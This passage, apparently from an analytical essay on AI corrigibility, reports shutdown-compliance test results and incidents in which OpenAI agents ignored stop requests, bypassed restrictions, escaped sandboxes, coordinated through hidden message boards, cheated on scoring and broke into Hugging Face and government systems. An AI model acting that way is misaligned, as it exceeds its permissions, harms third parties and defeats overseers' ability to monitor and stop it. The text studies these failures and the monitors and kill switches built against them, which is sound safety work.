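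They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and recordings of real developers working with coding agents (SWE-chat). With six wordings of the request, each tried at ten points in each record, this came to 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set without the signature check, and another in which they planted fake requests in files that the agent read during its task and the agent should not stop.

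| Model | Failed to stop, software repairs | Failed to stop, command line | Failed to stop, real sessions | Failed to stop, command line, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
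| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most of these models nearly always stop when they have a signature to check. But a small failure rate matters more when there are many agents. If an operator told 1,000 agents to stop and each had an independent 0.3% chance of carrying on, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would carry on.

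The wording of the request made a large difference. In the real sessions, "Stop now, please" failed 2.7% of the time, while an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer failed 0.4% of the time. Qwen ignored the polite version in 18.2% of cases. On command-line tasks without the signature check, a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget, followed by an order to terminate, failed 31.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the overseer's order.

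The results for fake requests show that obedience alone isn't enough. Gemini was among the better models at stopping for genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. An agent that anyone can switch off by leaving a sentence in a spreadsheet would be a poor choice for running a hospital or a power grid. A persistent system therefore needs a way to authenticate orders that still works after years of changes to its software and staff.

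### Survival, unfinished work or unclear orders

A model that doesn't stop might have some drive to survive. It might also be trying to finish its task, or be unsure whether it should obey the request. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised the last possibility in the title of a 2025 forum post, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

Unclear orders explain many of the failures. When the researchers added the signature check, Kimi's failure rate on command-line tasks fell from 29.1% to 3.9% and Fable 5's fell from 23% to zero, though DeepSeek's rose slightly. The new instructions also listed stopping as one of the agent's options, so the improvement may come partly from telling the agent that it is allowed to stop.

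Doubts about authority don't explain every failure, though. In the real sessions, 60.8% of the failures (roughly 180 cases out of 21,000) came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some of these may be less alarming than they sound, because in 18.5% of all failures in these sessions the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which I would call a mistake in filling in the form.

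The evidence for task completion is more direct. In 26% to 34% of failures, depending on the collection, the agent's stated reason was that the task came first or that it had nearly finished. After one budget warning, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out, treating an order to stop as a deadline. On software repairs, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the record to 6.1% near the end, when less work remained. Requests that cancelled the task, and so left nothing to finish, had the lowest failure rate in all three collections.

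The reasons the researchers list don't include a wish to go on existing. This is weak evidence against such a drive, because a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and in half of the failures on software repairs the model gave no reason. "Stop now, please" only tells the agent to leave its task, whereas the overseer's order tells it to terminate. A model trying to survive would presumably resist the order to terminate more, but in the real sessions the models resisted it less. The pattern isn't consistent, since a scheduled shutdown of the whole instance had the highest failure rate on command-line tasks, at 6.4%. The results can be explained without a drive to survive, though they don't rule one out.

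The remedy for an agent that keeps going when told to shut down depends on why it does so. A signature check helps if the order is unclear, while an agent that is too attached to its task needs training to leave work unfinished. Omohundro's chess robot is an example of the second kind, since it resists being switched off only because its goal is to win games.

A capable agent could also get a perfect score on these tests by manipulating its operator into never sending a shutdown request. The tested agents had only the goals in their instructions, so the results may not apply to a model that acquired a harmful goal in training.

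Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the researchers had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The command-line tests averaged 0.98 and the tests built from real sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of actual use (0.81). The failure rate was highest on the command-line tasks, which were the easiest to recognise. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the models were not simply behaving well whenever the setting looked artificial.

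### Training agents not to care how long they run

If attachment to unfinished work is part of the problem, developers could try training agents to have no preference for running longer, as Thornley proposes. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, largely succeeded with the coin-collecting gridworld agents. Thorstad describes their reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. The agent therefore does best by choosing the different lengths equally often.

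Neutrality is most useful when something outside the agent shuts it down. In *ShutdownMod* the agent has to shut itself down, and neutrality gives it no reason to obey the request. A language-model agent would need separate training to obey such requests. The gridworld results also don't show that neutrality would survive years of self-modification.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case in a real system, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they gave up and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

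In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public contest it was working on required posting them on a public website. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have prevented this before it published its results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries used it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security check. MONA is meant to prevent this kind of behaviour, in which each step looks acceptable by itself.

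OpenAI's staff paused access to the model. They built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether to continue. When the staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. That rating seems too low in one case, where the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, although the command timed out and never ran.

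OpenAI published this account on 20 July. By then, limited access had been back for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention since. OpenAI doesn't state how long the first failures went unnoticed or what the pause cost. People were watching a small deployment and could switch it off, which is roughly how correction is supposed to work, but they could not take back the published results.

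### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform on which people share AI models and data. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into it. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message for other agents in an internal software store. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but its significance didn't reach the people who handled the next problem.
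- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet.
- On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and over the next two days they extended their access.
- On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI led staff to start stopping the test runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

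OpenAI therefore noticed the breach eight days after it began, and 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs in between. Hugging Face had responded before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

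OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The tests also lacked the instructions and controls that its public products use. With those in place, models' tendency to attack infrastructure on the same kind of task can fall by a factor of more than 100.

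The agents' behaviour fits a goal of completing tasks better than a goal of surviving. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But it had broken into the company's servers, which shows that an agent doesn't need to value its own survival to do harm while nobody is stopping it.

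Several predictions from earlier arguments also came true here on a small scale. Separate runs formed a group through shared notes. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group, which is goal drift in a real setting. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. Erasing the notes didn't help for long, because the models that had created the first message board were still running and soon created another.

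There was some selection too. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and OpenAI says training then reinforced them. As in Ellen's account, nobody chose the behaviour. But OpenAI ran the training and could pause it and change what it rewarded.

OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and delayed other training. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The total cost to both companies is unknown.

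### Two pauses and a stop that failed

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company isolated its test environments more strictly and required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

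Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a monitor alerts staff to a serious problem, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Frequent false alarms tempt overseers to wait for proof of danger, but this rule requires them to justify letting the activity continue. In September, people still made the decision, and fully automatic shutdown was only a goal.

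On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times the limit in OpenAI's rule, before someone stopped it by hand.

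This was much faster than eight days, but the incident wasn't the first of its kind. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that OpenAI then found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. The monitor had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. Some alerts had seemed harmless because the agent, although it had got out, didn't get the information it was after. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient.

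On 25 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. OpenAI disclosed the same day that agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, though they apparently obtained nothing that wasn't public.

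Other cases from the same months came to light even later. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the government on 10 September. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) mentions a German website for programmers that a group of OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used as a forum. The takeover became known only in September.

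| Case | Time before OpenAI noticed | Who stopped it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Not stated | OpenAI staff | A period without access, results made public |
| Australian portal, June | 54 days | Nobody, as far as is known; a later review found it | Access to some non-public files, but no individual's data |
| Hugging Face, July | 8 days from the break-in | Hugging Face contained it, then OpenAI staff ended the runs | Perhaps $4–15 million in computing power for the investigation, and delayed training |
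| Outside chatbot, September | About 15 minutes | OpenAI staff, by hand, over two and a half hours after the alert | An abandoned training run and an 11-day pause |

### What OpenAI changed in the autumn

Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* evidently counts the 11 days from the incident, since the wider pause had been public for only six. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which the company repaired. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there may be routes that take more effort.

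Outside reviewers also found weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI-safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their review earlier in the year had found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

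The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains Control Room, a new emergency stop that OpenAI described in November. Every research job has an identification number, and before the software that runs a model produces any output, it checks with Control Room that no one has stopped the job. The monitor can also order a stop. If Control Room fails, models subject to this check can't run until it is working again. The check was already required for research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

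A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent permissions instead of checking each time. OpenAI wants to reduce this to zero. In the cases so far, this delay matters less than the time taken to detect the problem, though CNews relays the question of how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds. If Control Room had worked in September and the monitor had triggered it directly, the model would have had outside access for about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours, and almost all of those 16 minutes would have passed before the alert. In July, OpenAI took eight days to notice the breach, so a faster switch would have made no practical difference.

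Control Room withdraws the computing power that the model runs on, so even an agent that refuses every request stops. This also answers the worry about 1,000 agents that each have a small chance of carrying on. But it covers only OpenAI's own computers, so it could not stop a copy of the weights on someone else's machine, or an ordinary program that an agent had left running elsewhere.

### Obedient agents and late orders

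The test results are consistent with the incidents, though they seem to conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in at most 0.3% of the signed requests in each collection, which is among the best results in *ShutdownMod*. Agents based on the same model also took part in the Hugging Face breach, where they copied private test data into a public collection. Those agents were running with fewer safeguards than usual, but the results would be consistent even without that difference. The tests measure what a model does after someone tells it to stop, and for most of July nobody told the agents to stop.

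None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an agent that refused a direct order to stop. Instead, people noticed too late in the Hugging Face case, and the switch didn't work in September. Once OpenAI's leaders understood the danger, they were willing to pause, though only for weeks. It would be harder to pause a system that many people depended on every day.

We can't calculate a hazard rate from the incidents. *ShutdownMod* has a known number of tests, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agent runs produced the company's handful of incidents. The list also includes only the cases that someone found, several of them after months. Most of the evidence comes from the company whose agents were responsible, which has been unusually open about the incidents but judged for itself which were serious. Stricter monitoring also reveals more incidents, so a longer list next year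 would not necessarily mean that agents had become more dangerous.

The record is mixed for systems whose safety depends on someone stopping them. People did stop these systems, and nobody died, but that was partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. An eight-day delay would be far more dangerous with an agent whose task or mistake could cause a catastrophe within an hour.

All of these systems ran on chips and electricity that people supplied, so people could always switch off the computers. The tests and incidents therefore neither support nor refute Landry and Ellen's claim, which is about self-sufficient machinery.
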